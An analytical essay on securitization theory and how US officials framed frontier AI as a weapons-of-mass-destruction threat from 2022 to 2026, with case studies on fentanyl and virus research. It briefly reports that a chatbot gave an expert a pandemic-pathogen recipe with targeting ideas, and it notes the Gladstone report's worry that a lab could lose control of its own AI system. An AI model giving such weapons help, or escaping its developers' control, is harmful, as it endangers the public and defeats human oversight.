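# Treating frontier AI as a weapons-of-mass-destruction threat: a securitization analysis

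## What securitization means and why it is applied to AI

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept and treat an issue as a threat that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. Researchers in Copenhagen developed a theory of it in the late 1980s and 1990s, which international relations scholars have since used to study migration, religion, climate change and epidemics. Artificial intelligence is a newer case. Between 2022 and 2026, officials, scientists and AI companies, mainly in the United States, warned that the most capable AI models could help people build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and parts of the American national-security establishment took up the issue.

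How a government handles an AI model depends partly on how officials describe it. A chatbot described as a consumer product falls to the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against a seller's false advertising and publishes its complaints. If an employer uses the same chatbot to sort job applications, it is a workplace tool and the employer must obey anti-discrimination law. A rejected applicant can go to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and then to court. If the worry is that the chatbot could guide someone through making a nerve agent, defence, intelligence and nuclear agencies get involved, and some of the evidence is secret.

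A bill proposed in November 2026 shows what describing AI as a weapon could look like in law. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, access to powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. Car safety works quite differently. A federal agency crashes cars with dummies inside them into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to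 the White House* (Associated Press, 2026).

### Security as a speech act

Securitization theory began in a dispute over how much the word "security" should cover. As the Cold War ended, some scholars wanted security studies to stay with military force, while others wanted to include poverty, migration and the environment. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Ole Wæver, then at Copenhagen's Conflict and Peace Research Institute, argued that those who wanted to broaden the field had kept two assumptions of the tradition they criticised: that security exists as a reality before anyone speaks of it, and that more of it is always better. He pointed out that if security means everything politically desirable, the concept has no content left. Because of the word's history, calling pollution a security problem also still suggests a threat, a defence and a large role for the state, which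 may be a poor way to deal with pollution.

Wæver proposed to study "security" as a speech act, an idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Austin drew attention to sentences that do something instead of describing the world, such as a promise, a bet or the naming of a ship. These sentences succeed or fail depending on the circumstances, rather than being true or false. For example, a passer-by can't name a ship by shouting a name at it. In Wæver's account, saying "security" is also an act, by which a state representative claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" against a danger.

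Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) developed this into a full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, and that theory is the core of what scholars now call the Copenhagen School. They place issues in three categories. An issue is non-politicized if the government takes no interest in it, and politicized if it is part of normal public policy, with laws, budgets and open disagreement. It is securitized once somebody has presented it as a threat to survival and the relevant audience has accepted that it may be handled outside the established rules. Desecuritization is the return of an issue to ordinary politics. The book covers political, economic, societal and environmental threats as well as military ones.

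Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter *Securitization Theory* uses the Covid-19 pandemic to show how the parts of the theory fit together. One speaker in the example is the French president, Emmanuel Macron, who told his country in March 2020 that it was "at war".

| Part of the theory | Meaning | France, March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Securitizing actor | The person or body that declares something existentially threatened | President Macron |
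| Existential threat | The danger to survival that the actor names | The virus |
| Referent object | What the actor says is under threat and deserves protection | French citizens and the cohesion of the nation |
| Audience | Those whose acceptance the move needs | The citizens, and parliament |
| Extraordinary measures | Actions that bypass normal rules or procedures and that the actor defends by appeal to survival | Lockdown and curfews |

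Macron's speech was at first only a securitizing move, meaning an attempt to have the issue treated this way. It would become securitization only if the audience accepted both the description of the danger and the measures. Most people did stay at home, and parliament voted a state of health emergency within about a week, but even in this textbook case the lockdown began before the vote. Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, complains that researchers often cannot tell which audience counts or when it has been persuaded.

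Securitizing moves can fail, and the 1998 book lists three conditions that make success more likely. The first is that the speaker follows what the book calls the grammar of security, which means saying that survival is at stake, the matter is urgent and other business must wait. Macron did this with his war language. The second is the speaker's standing with the audience, and a head of state starts with a lot of it. The third is the nature of the alleged threat, which can make the claim easier or harder to believe. French viewers, for example, had already seen pictures of overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy. But the disease alone did not determine how leaders responded. Swedish leaders, as Baele and Thomson note, avoided securitizing language and appealed to individual responsibility instead.

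The book also describes functional actors, who strongly influence decisions in the field but are neither the thing under threat nor the ones calling for its protection. In the pandemic, a ventilator manufacturer would be an example. An AI developer can also be a functional actor until its executives start warning of weapons themselves and become securitizing actors.

The theory's founders regarded desecuritization as the better outcome in the long run, because treating an issue as an emergency narrows the room for political argument and can set off rounds of escalation between states. Later writers have disputed that preference, some arguing that a real emergency may call for emergency treatment.

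### Acceptance is a separate matter from truth

Scholars who use securitization theory study how a claim about a threat gains acceptance and what follows when it does. Their analysis does not establish whether the claim is correct. This focus goes back to Austin's theory of speech acts, because if saying "security" is an act, the first question is whether it succeeded.

A serious danger may never reach the security agenda, while a smaller one may dominate it. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short explainer on the theory, gives the example of road deaths, which far outnumber deaths from terrorism each year. Societies accept traffic accidents as a fact of life, whereas governments have used terrorism since September 2001 to justify mass surveillance and war. A claim that something is a security threat can also be both successful and true, as with Covid-19. In *The Securitization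 of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out that when an issue has been securitized, we know that someone portrayed it persuasively, but not whether it endangers anyone's survival.

Calling the weapons warnings about AI a securitizing move therefore does not imply that they are exaggerated. Whether the warnings are right depends largely on uplift, the ability a person gains from an AI model beyond what other tools, such as a search engine, already provide. Researchers can assess uplift through experiments and by consulting people who know how weapons are made, but not by analyzing speeches. Evidence about uplift still matters to the political analysis, partly because good evidence makes a claim easier to accept and partly because judging whether a response was proportionate requires some view of the danger.

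### Why scholars apply the theory to AI

Different parts of the US government have described AI in very different terms. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 texts by government bodies, technical organisations and news media, and tagged passages by theme. In President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, regulation accounted for about 20 percent of the tags and militarization for under 2 percent. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, regulation accounted for about 3 percent and militarization for 11 percent. That report also mentioned China 696 times. Counts like these are good evidence of what the speakers said but poor evidence of what any audience accepted, which securitization theory also requires.

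Arguably, people should also accept claims that AI is a weapons threat more readily than other claims about AI. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence in world politics, observes that people judge everyday uses of AI by their own experience, which competes with alarming stories about them. People have no such experience of an abstract and distant threat. *High vs. Low AGI* adds that security agencies have unusual control over how such threats are presented, because they can classify information and decide who takes part in sensitive programmes. Very few people have tried to culture a pathogen with a chatbot's help, so by this reasoning the weapons claim should meet little resistance. But everyday experience could also make people more sceptical, because those who use a chatbot for homework and emails may find it hard to imagine it helping someone commit mass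 murder.

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, finds that securitization theory explains why AI reached the security agenda but explains little about how governments turn an accepted threat into working policy. Understanding that requires looking at particular institutions and what they are able to do.

### The models, the weapons and the agencies

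Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because the same model writes software, summarises contracts and answers questions about chemistry, there is no separate weapons product to ban. A model that leads the field one year may be unremarkable the next, but any help it could give a weapons maker has not diminished. Governments have therefore had to decide for themselves which models their rules cover. Biden's order required developers to report on the training and testing of models above a certain threshold, and President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 uses the term "covered frontier models".

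CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, the official grouping of weapons that cause mass casualties. Chemical weapons, such as nerve agents, poison people. Biological weapons use living pathogens, some of which spread from person to person, or toxins that organisms produce. Nuclear weapons produce a nuclear explosion, while radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without one. The obstacles to making these weapons differ a great deal. Building a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply, whereas more of the difficulty in making a biological weapon lies in knowledge and laboratory skill. Cyberattacks fall outside CBRN, although lawmakers often mention them together, as Gottheimer and Lawler did in their bill.

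The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and recently changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is small, with a budget of $10 million a year according to the Associated Press, which also reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear political interference with findings on matters such as bioweapons, while others think closeness to the president might bring the center more money and attention. Federal testers also cannot require developers to give them access to a model. MeriTalk reports that under Trump's June order, developers may give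 the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners, and that the order rules out using this arrangement for mandatory licensing.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is CAISI's British counterpart and also tests frontier models. By the Associated Press's figures, its budget is about eight times as large as CAISI's, although Britain's AI industry is far smaller than that of the US. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security". The government said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons. The renaming is a clear example of a speech act, though it does not by itself show that the institute's daily work changed.

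The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons and their secrets. AI developers need its help because US law keeps much of nuclear weapon design secret, so a company may be unable to tell whether its model's answer on the subject is dangerous or nonsense. People with access to the secrets have to judge. In biology, much of the relevant science is published in journals, so outside experts can do more of the checking.

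Officials could talk about weapons constantly and still govern AI much as they govern medicines. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that the reporting duties in Biden's order are standard in the pharmaceutical and aviation industries and didn't require securitization. They think a system in which the government registers, monitors and controls every model above a certain level of capability probably would. American policy from 2022 to 2026 falls somewhere between these two very different arrangements. The questions are whether the weapons claim led officials to treat frontier AI as a security matter, how far they went, and what benefits and drawbacks followed.

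## How to tell a securitized issue from a managed risk

Most real cases do not fit the 1998 Copenhagen framework neatly. Officials may act before anyone has agreed to anything, or publicly agree and then do nothing unusual. Scholars have argued for more than twenty years about which of these cases count as securitization.

### Whose agreement counts

Part of the difficulty comes from the framework itself. The 1998 book kept Wæver's idea that saying "security" is a complete act in itself, but it also made success depend on an audience. *WMD, WMD, WMD*, an article on the political use of that phrase, notes the tension between these two ideas. If the words alone create the emergency, it's hard to see what the audience has left to decide.

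In *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005), Thierry Balzacq argued that the audience is central to securitization. He treated securitization as persuasion, which depends on what listeners already believe, the circumstances and the power each side holds. He also distinguished moral support, where people agree with the speaker, from formal support, where an institution authorises the action.

Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, applied Balzacq's ideas to Britain's decision to join the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He found that the public could lend moral support to the view that Iraq was a security matter, but that parliament's formal support for the extraordinary measures mattered more. Roe therefore divides securitization into a stage of identification, when people accept that there is a threat, and a stage of mobilization, when an institution approves the government's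 proposed response. The two are separate because a British voter could believe that Saddam Hussein was dangerous and still march against the war.

The distinction between moral and formal support also applies to AI. A survey in which most Americans said they feared AI-designed viruses would be evidence of moral support. A vote in Congress to let an agency block a dangerous model would be formal support, which a survey cannot replace. But American presidents can do a good deal by executive order, without a vote in Congress. In that case, the people whose acceptance matters are the officials who carry out the order, the companies that comply with it and the judges who hear challenges to it.

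Rita Floyd no longer treats the audience's approval as necessary for securitization. In her view, a securitizing actor either warns an aggressor or promises to protect someone, so the audience is whoever the actor addresses, and its response may or may not matter. If an aggressor heeds the warning, the actor no longer needs to act, so acceptance can stop a securitization. People who refuse protection may get it anyway. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, gives the invasion of Iraq as an example, since there was no evidence that ordinary Iraqis wanted the United States to free them.

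She also limits securitizing actors to those who can act on the threat or order others to. Everyone else makes what she calls a securitizing request. On her account, an AI executive who warns senators about bioweapons has made a request, and the securitizing actor is whoever in government then acts. The Copenhagen account would make the executive the actor and the senators the audience. These labels matter less than the sequence of persuasion they help identify. A scientist may persuade an adviser, who persuades a president, who then has to persuade Congress. A researcher has to name who accepted the weapons claim and when, because saying that "the audience" accepted it is too vague to check.

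### Routine work and broken rules

The political sociologist Didier Bigo doubts that dramatic speeches matter as much as the Copenhagen School supposed. He studied migration in Europe, where police officers, border guards and intelligence staff did much to turn migrants into a security problem through their daily work of building databases, checking visas and exchanging files. No leader had to declare an emergency first. Scholars who share this focus on security professionals are known as the Paris School. If they are right, a nuclear-weapons laboratory that starts testing chatbots can change how the government treats chatbots even if no politician mentions the tests.

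Jef Huysmans calls such routines "little security nothings" because each looks trivial but together they have a cumulative effect. Wæver asked in reply how Huysmans could recognise them as security once he had given up the dramatic form that defined it. The question is fair, because food inspectors also keep databases and run tests, and their work isn't usually considered security.

Floyd says that securitization has succeeded when an actor identifies a threat that justifies a response, the actor or a subordinate changes behaviour, and the actor justifies the change by pointing to that threat. A new testing programme therefore counts as successful securitization if the people in charge say they created it because of the weapons danger, but not if they would have created it anyway. Reading speeches isn't enough to establish this, so she recommends adding interviews, observation and policy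 analysis.

The founders were also unclear about whether a government has to break rules for an issue to count as securitized. Their 1998 book lists "breaking free of rules" among the components of securitization, but on the page before, they write that "we do not push the demand so high" as to require that anyone adopt an emergency measure. The difference matters in democracies, where governments facing a crisis usually pass new laws rather than suspend existing ones.

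Floyd describes several kinds of exceptional measures in a liberal democracy. A legislature may pass laws that would be unacceptable without the threat, or grant the government emergency powers. The government may also use its existing security agencies or emergency laws to deal with an issue they have not dealt with before. Fast-tracking a bill can also count, because it cuts short the usual debate. Anything officials can do under existing, non-emergency law is unexceptional.

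Floyd argues that securitization can succeed on either side of the line she draws. This fits how many officials see their own work, but it makes the concept very broad. It covers an agency that mentions a threat and redesigns a form, as well as a president who takes over a factory. Floyd anticipates this objection and replies that it troubles only scholars who think they understand security better than its practitioners do. But her account of exceptions is more useful than her definition of success for measuring how far a government has moved away from ordinary politics.

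### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Other scholars had suggested that climate change had been securitized, but Olaf Corry thought much of what they described was a different kind of politics, which he calls riskification. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, separates direct causes of harm, such as an invading army, from conditions that make harm possible, such as houses on a flood plain. Riskification deals with the conditions. The flood plain can't be removed, so the sensible response is to build differently and maintain the defences. Riskification favours long-term precautions over emergency action, and Corry insists that it has its own dangers.

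*Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) compares threat, risk and ordinary politics, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted its scheme for AI. The table below follows this scheme, with invented examples in the last row.

| | Threat-based securitization | Riskification | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Something is about to harm what we value | Conditions exist that could lead to harm | We can measure this issue, adjust it and bargain over it |
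| Aim | Defend against the threat | Make what we value more resilient and easier to govern | Get the most benefit by trading one good against another |
| What it licenses | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautions and safety margins | Compromise |
| AI and weapons | Officials shut down a model because terrorists are using it to make a nerve agent | Officials test every new model in case it could help a novice | Officials weigh the cost of testing against faster drug discovery |

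Scholars don't agree on the vocabulary. Some use "securitization" for the first two columns and call the first one "threatification". Under that usage, any lasting precaution on AI would count as securitization, which would settle too much in advance. Corry's narrower usage leaves open whether a given precaution counts. Floyd objects that scholars should not tell officials they are managing a risk when the officials believe they are providing security. The officials' belief is worth recording, but it doesn't show which powers they used.

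The columns are ideal types, and most cases fall somewhere between them. *Variations of riskification* (Barquet, Morsut and colleagues, 2024), a study of how four flood-prone European cities adapt to climate change, places cases on a scale from ordinary politics to full securitization. It examines language, actors and policy tools separately, which is wise because these often indicate different degrees of securitization. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) found apocalyptic images throughout global climate debates, but these usually led to risk management and only rarely to exceptional measures. Rhinard and colleagues found something like the reverse in national climate policy, where governments presented risk-oriented securitization as "business as usual".

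Riskification can also do harm. Barquet and colleagues point out that technical experts often manage risks far from public view, and that presenting danger as constant and ordinary can justify controls across the whole of society. Precautions may also continue indefinitely, whereas people can at least ask when an emergency will end.

American policy on dangerous virus research shows how one issue can move along the scale. *Gain-of-function virology as dual-use research of concern* (Kelle and Dando, 2026) traces the government's handling of experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies listed seven kinds of worrying experiment, such as making a vaccine ineffective, but relied largely on scientists to regulate themselves. In 2014 staff at a federal laboratory were possibly exposed to anthrax, and forgotten vials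 of smallpox virus turned up in a storage room. The White House then paused new funding for some of this research while it decided which studies should go ahead and under what conditions. Kelle and Dando class both episodes as riskification.

The Covid-19 pandemic, and the suspicion that it began in a laboratory, led senators and then President Trump to take up the issue. His order of May 2025 described unregulated research of this kind as a danger to the lives of Americans. It ended federal funding for dangerous experiments and gave officials 120 days to set up stricter oversight. Kelle and Dando call this a response to a threat. The government withheld money in both 2014 and 2025, so the measure alone can't explain why the two cases are labeled differently. The description of the danger, the people in charge and the purpose of withholding the money had changed.

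### Classifying a duty to report test results

Suppose that AI developers must tell the government their models' results in tests for weapons-related skills. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's comparison with medicines and aircraft is reasonable, but it covers only the duty to report. The requirement could count as either managing a risk or securitizing an issue, depending on who receives the results, under what legal power and for what purpose.

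The same requirement for AI developers to report test results could be ordinary politics, riskification or securitization, depending on how the government justifies and handles it. It is ordinary politics if Congress debates the requirement and a civilian regulator publishes the results and weighs them against a model's benefits. It is riskification if the regulator collects results from every large developer year after year, in case some future model helps a weapons maker. It is securitization if a president cites an imminent attack, uses an emergency power and has the results sent secretly to an intelligence agency.

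The reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order doesn't fit neatly into any of these, but it is probably best described as riskification that relied on a security power. Its language was mostly about risk, and it asked for information without giving officials a veto over releases. Its legal basis, though, was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. Using a defence law for a new civilian technology comes close to one of Floyd's exceptions, although officials had long used the act for routine surveys of industry.

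### What counting words can show

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make the most direct attempt to sort American statements about AI into threat talk and risk talk. They found the government texts in their sample of 25 by searching department websites for documents that discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. For news coverage, they chose CNN and the *New York Times*.

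The researchers then tagged passages with thirty codes, some taken from securitization theory and others added after a first round of reading. They used software to count how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. They treated urgent calls to action and the language of security threats as signs of a threat logic, and mentions of underlying causes, everyday dangers and familiar kinds of regulation as signs of a risk logic. Across all the texts, "risk" appeared 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times.

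The sharpest contrast is still between Biden's order and the report of the National Security Commission on AI. The order had nearly thirteen regulation tags for every militarization tag (20.32 against 1.60 percent of its codings), while the commission's report had about three militarization tags for every regulation tag (10.67 against 3.34 percent). A 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service had an even higher share of militarization tags, at 43.7 percent. Two of the 25 texts, including a State Department text from September 2024, used no security language of either kind.

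Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the differences come mainly from each institution's purpose. A security commission looks for adversaries, while a White House running domestic policy looks for rules. They also note that most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they call this inconclusive because an order Trump issued in 2020 leans towards the risk-based approach.

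The pairs of codes are more useful for assessing the weapons claim. In these texts, regulation appeared with "catastrophic" 19 times and with "adversary" once, while militarization appeared with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic". Much of the catastrophe language came from international statements by scientists, so the pattern may reflect who wrote the texts more than how the US government thinks.

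The study selected its government documents because they discussed security or risk, so its numbers don't measure how much of Washington's talk about AI concerns security. The article dates the commission's report to November 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT and four before Biden's order, and the timing alone could explain part of the gap. The article also reports no check on whether a second reader would have tagged the passages the same way.

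Another problem is that the study measures security talk about AI in general, and the weapons claim is only one part of that. None of the codes with published counts covers biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and "terrorism" rarely appeared alongside the main codes. A passage about military drones would presumably count as militarization, but a warning that a lone amateur could grow a virus might not.

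Most importantly, the counts don't show whether anyone was persuaded. A commission can mention an adversary on every page of a report that no one in Congress acts on. Evidence of acceptance has to come from other sources, such as votes, budgets, court rulings and the behaviour of officials and companies. Counting also gives every tagged passage the same weight, although a single clause that bases an order on the Defense Production Act may matter more than fifty mentions of risk.

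### A checklist for partial securitization

Five questions capture most of what the disputes leave standing.

| Question | Evidence for yes | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone with authority claim that AI could cause mass harm? | A public or internal statement that names mass casualties | General talk of "AI risks" |
| Did they say it was urgent? | A claim that normal procedures would be too slow | A plan to monitor a problem that may grow |
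| Did a relevant audience accept the claim? | A vote, a budget, or officials and companies changing what they do | Press coverage or speeches |
| Did special measures follow? | Treatment that comparable technologies don't get, which officials justify by the danger | A duty that drug makers also have |
| Did the government bypass rules? | Emergency powers, or secrecy where officials would normally publish | A new law passed after normal debate |

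The first question is about mass harm rather than survival, which is a looser standard than the original theory's. Wertman and Kaunert (2023) describe "existential threat" as a code name for a severe and acute threat to the foundations of the existing order. A nerve-agent attack on one city would be horrific, but the United States would survive it. Floyd notes that American governments regularly securitize dangers on this smaller scale, and a test that excluded them would miss most of the weapons debate.

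Special measures and bypassed rules have separate rows because the founders never settled whether securitization needs both. If all five answers are yes, the case is full securitization even by their strictest standard. If the first four are yes and the last is no, it is partial. A claim of urgent mass harm that no relevant audience accepts remains a securitizing move. If officials accept the danger but respond with lasting precautions and no urgency, the case is riskification. The verdict can differ between agencies, and it can change when a law expires or a new president takes office.

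Trump's 2025 order on virus research clearly meets only some of the criteria for a securitized issue. It described a threat of mass death and treated the matter as urgent. Acceptance was mixed. Some senators had already called for legal controls, but Kelle and Dando cite news reports that health officials tried to keep the restrictions small. Cutting off a whole class of experiments was a special measure, but it is much less clear that the president bypassed any rule, since a government can ordinarily stop paying for research it funds.

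## Three different claims behind the words weapons of mass destruction

People who warn that AI is a weapons-of-mass-destruction (WMD) threat may mean that it helps people make such weapons, that it is such a weapon, or that it resembles nuclear technology and governments should control it the same way. Speakers often shift from one claim to another, which is easy to do because the phrase has never had a single meaning.

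### A term with many definitions

The earliest known use of the phrase dates from December 1937, when Cosmo Gordon Lang, the Archbishop of Canterbury, wrote of new "weapons of mass destruction" in a Christmas message. Aircraft had recently bombed cities in Spain and China, and nobody had yet built an atomic bomb. *Farewell to WMD* (Enemark, 2011) traces the official language back at least to November 1945, when the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for the elimination of atomic weapons and others "adaptable to mass destruction".

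In 1948 the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments defined weapons of mass destruction, largely to establish which weapons fell outside its remit. It listed atomic weapons, radioactive weapons, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, then added any future weapon with comparable destructive effects. According to TIME's *ARMAMENTS*, a short news item on the commission's discussions, the American adviser Franklin Lindsay proposed to include any invention that could destroy life and property on the scale of a plague, flood, famine or earthquake, whatever the type of weapon.

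American law defines the term much more broadly. In *When Is a Drug a Weapon?*, Del Terzo and Dunne (2025) find at least four definitions in federal statutes. The broadest, in the criminal code, covers explosives such as bombs and grenades as well as toxic chemicals, biological agents and radiological weapons, and it sets no minimum number of victims. Prosecutors used it against Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, and courts have applied it to people with pipe bombs. Two other statutes count only weapons that are intended or able to kill or seriously injure "a significant number of people", a number Congress never specified.

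Seth Carus surveyed the history of the term "weapons of mass destruction" for the US National Defense University and found dozens of definitions in use. Michelle Bentley, a scholar of international relations, argues that American politicians have reshaped the concept to suit the policies they wanted. Before the invasion of Iraq, for example, officials could use the term for both a mustard-gas shell and a nuclear bomb, although the bomb could kill far more people.

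### The fentanyl order

On December 15, 2025, President Trump designated illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that doctors also prescribe for pain, and its core precursor chemicals as weapons of mass destruction. His order, *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (Federal Register, 2025), justifies the designation mainly by the drug's potency, since two milligrams can kill, and by the hundreds of thousands of Americans who have died of overdoses. It also raises the possibility of a terrorist attack with fentanyl, but most of its instructions concern trafficking.

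According to Axios' *Trump designates fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction* (2025), Trump told reporters, "No bomb does what this is doing." Terrance Cole, who heads the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), wrote in DEA's *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025) that the drug was "a mass-casualty threat, not a routine narcotics case". This is a very clear securitizing move. But in Trump's first term, according to Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?*, the DEA and others said they already had adequate tools, and resistance inside the government stopped the idea of designating fentanyl a WMD.

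Fentanyl fits the criminal statute poorly. A chemical weapon under that law must be "designed or intended" to cause death or serious injury, and as Del Terzo and Dunne point out, drug dealers generally want their customers to stay alive. The best counterargument is that fentanyl could be used to kill many people. A kilogram contains roughly 500,000 lethal doses, and in 2002 Russian forces killed more than 110 hostages by pumping a fentanyl derivative into a Moscow theatre seized by Chechen terrorists. A weapon's capability does matter under some of the other statutes, but a president can't rewrite any of them by executive order. Brookings suggests that the designation now lets the government bring WMD terrorism charges against cartel members. Del Terzo and Dunne are more convincing, because prosecutors would still have to prove that trafficking meets the definition Congress wrote.

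The president can, however, change how agencies behave. Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to use intelligence on weapons proliferation to find smuggling networks. He also asked the defence secretary and the attorney general to consider whether the military should help the Justice Department under a statute on WMD emergencies. Federal law generally keeps soldiers out of police work, but this statute makes an exception when lives are in immediate danger and civilian police can't cope. If judges accepted trafficking as a WMD offence, prosecutors could also permanently confiscate traffickers' property through civil proceedings, which require less proof than criminal trials. The label adds less to sanctions, because a 2021 order by President Biden already targets traffickers' assets.

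Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl ‘Weapon of Mass Destruction’* (2025) warns of militarized policing and abusive military action. An expert quoted by PolitiFact thought the order might provide a "political hook for military action", but doubted that Trump needed one, because presidents already claim very broad powers to use force.

Early evidence suggests that the label has affected priorities more than criminal charges. In March 2026 a grand jury in Ohio indicted six Chinese nationals and two companies accused of selling fentanyl precursors and chemicals for diluting the drug. Newsmax's *DOJ* (2026) lists charges including drug conspiracy, money laundering and attempted support for a Mexican cartel that the State Department had already designated as terrorist, but no WMD charge. Some of the alleged conduct may predate the order, so this one indictment can't establish whether the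 label affects charges. In Delaware, the chief federal prosecutor told WHYY's *‘They are dealing poison’* that his office was taking small fentanyl cases it previously lacked the capacity for, though it had stepped up its work with state prosecutors before the order. Vanguardia's *Fentanilo es catalogado como arma de destrucción masiva por Estados Unidos* reports that the government's 2026 drug strategy repeats the label and calls for using intelligence and counterterrorism centres.

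Brookings worries that if governments start to label every potent drug a weapon of mass destruction, controls on actual nuclear, chemical and biological weapons will weaken. The same could happen with software. A president who declared a frontier model a WMD would not make it one under the criminal code, but officials might still move people and money from securing laboratories and uranium stores to dealing with the model.

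### What each claim requires

| Claim | What would have to be true | Policy that follows |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people make such weapons | A model supplies knowledge or skill that the person lacks and can't easily get elsewhere, and the person can obtain the materials | Test models for weapons skills, block dangerous answers and guard the materials |
| AI is such a weapon | A model can cause mass death or destruction without a separate bomb, germ or poison | Restrict who may build or hold the model, and guard it as closely as a warhead |
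| AI resembles nuclear technology | AI shares the features that make particular nuclear controls work | Inspections, treaties and limits on key inputs such as advanced chips |

*The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) argues that AI helps people build weapons. It describes how Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a dozen test tubes to the office building beside the West Wing in 2023. They held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if someone assembled them properly. He said a chatbot had given him the recipe, along with ideas about targets and weather. Because Casagrande was already an expert, the demonstration couldn't establish how much the same chatbot would help a beginner, which researchers still dispute.

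Hersman and Nelson also think companies focus too much on a lone terrorist with a pandemic virus. Making sarin, a nerve agent, involves quite different steps from growing a virus, so a model that fails a test on viruses might still be useful to someone making sarin. They want separate tests for chemical weapons, improvised explosives and germs that don't spread between people, and partnerships to share secret government intelligence with AI companies. These proposals make sense only if the danger comes from people who use AI to make weapons. A test for knowledge of nerve agents would not show whether a model could itself do harm on a huge scale.

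The claim that AI is itself a weapon is much harder to support. None of the four American definitions mentions software. The UN's clause on future weapons fits better, but a model would need destructive effects comparable to those of the listed weapons, and no AI model has yet killed people on that scale. The fentanyl order offers an easier route, because Trump designated the precursor chemicals as well as the drug. If officials treated AI models as precursors, a model that helps people make weapons would by definition be a weapon. Officials could then use evidence that a chatbot gives useful laboratory advice to justify controls meant for warheads.

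### "WMD-like" and "WMD-enabling"

In March 2024 the company Gladstone AI published a report that the State Department had commissioned. Claims Journal's *AI is Creating New Categories of Weapons of Mass Destruction* summarises it. Gladstone spent a year on the report and spoke to about 200 people in government, cloud computing, AI safety and the leading AI laboratories. Gladstone concluded that advanced AI was creating new categories of both "WMD-like" and "WMD-enabling" catastrophic risk.

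The two phrases imply different remedies. If AI is WMD-enabling, the main task is to keep dangerous help away from people who would misuse it. An American company could keep building more capable models as long as it protected them from theft and controlled what users could do with them. If AI is WMD-like, the model may be dangerous in anyone's hands, including its developer's. Those safeguards are then not enough, and the government needs some say over whether the company builds the model at all.

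Gladstone's two main concerns follow roughly the same division. The company worried that foreign thieves might steal a model and use it against the United States, and that a laboratory might lose control of its own system. Better laboratory security helps prevent theft but does little about loss of control. Gladstone recommended export controls and other interim safeguards, followed by a new American regulatory agency and finally international rules. Someone worried only about stolen models could accept the export controls and see no need for the agency.

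The report also borrowed the idea of breakout time from nuclear policy, where it means how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. It used "AI breakout timelines" for the time an actor would need to train a system equal to the current best. The comparison works for a country that has to train a model from scratch, but a spy who copies a finished model doesn't need that time.

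### Where the nuclear analogy holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. The similarities they cite are mainly about the stakes. Both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs and have peaceful and harmful uses. Both could cause a catastrophe, and states want both for advantage over their rivals. These similarities are good reasons for governments to pay attention to AI, but they don't show that nuclear controls would work on it.

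Nuclear controls rely heavily on scarce physical material, which inspectors can count and weigh. A trained AI model is a file. Anyone who has it can copy it almost for free, and once a developer releases it publicly, nobody can reliably get it back. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. The same model may also serve a hospital, a school and an army. Several works in the review add that governments don't agree on how dangerous AI is, while the bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons.

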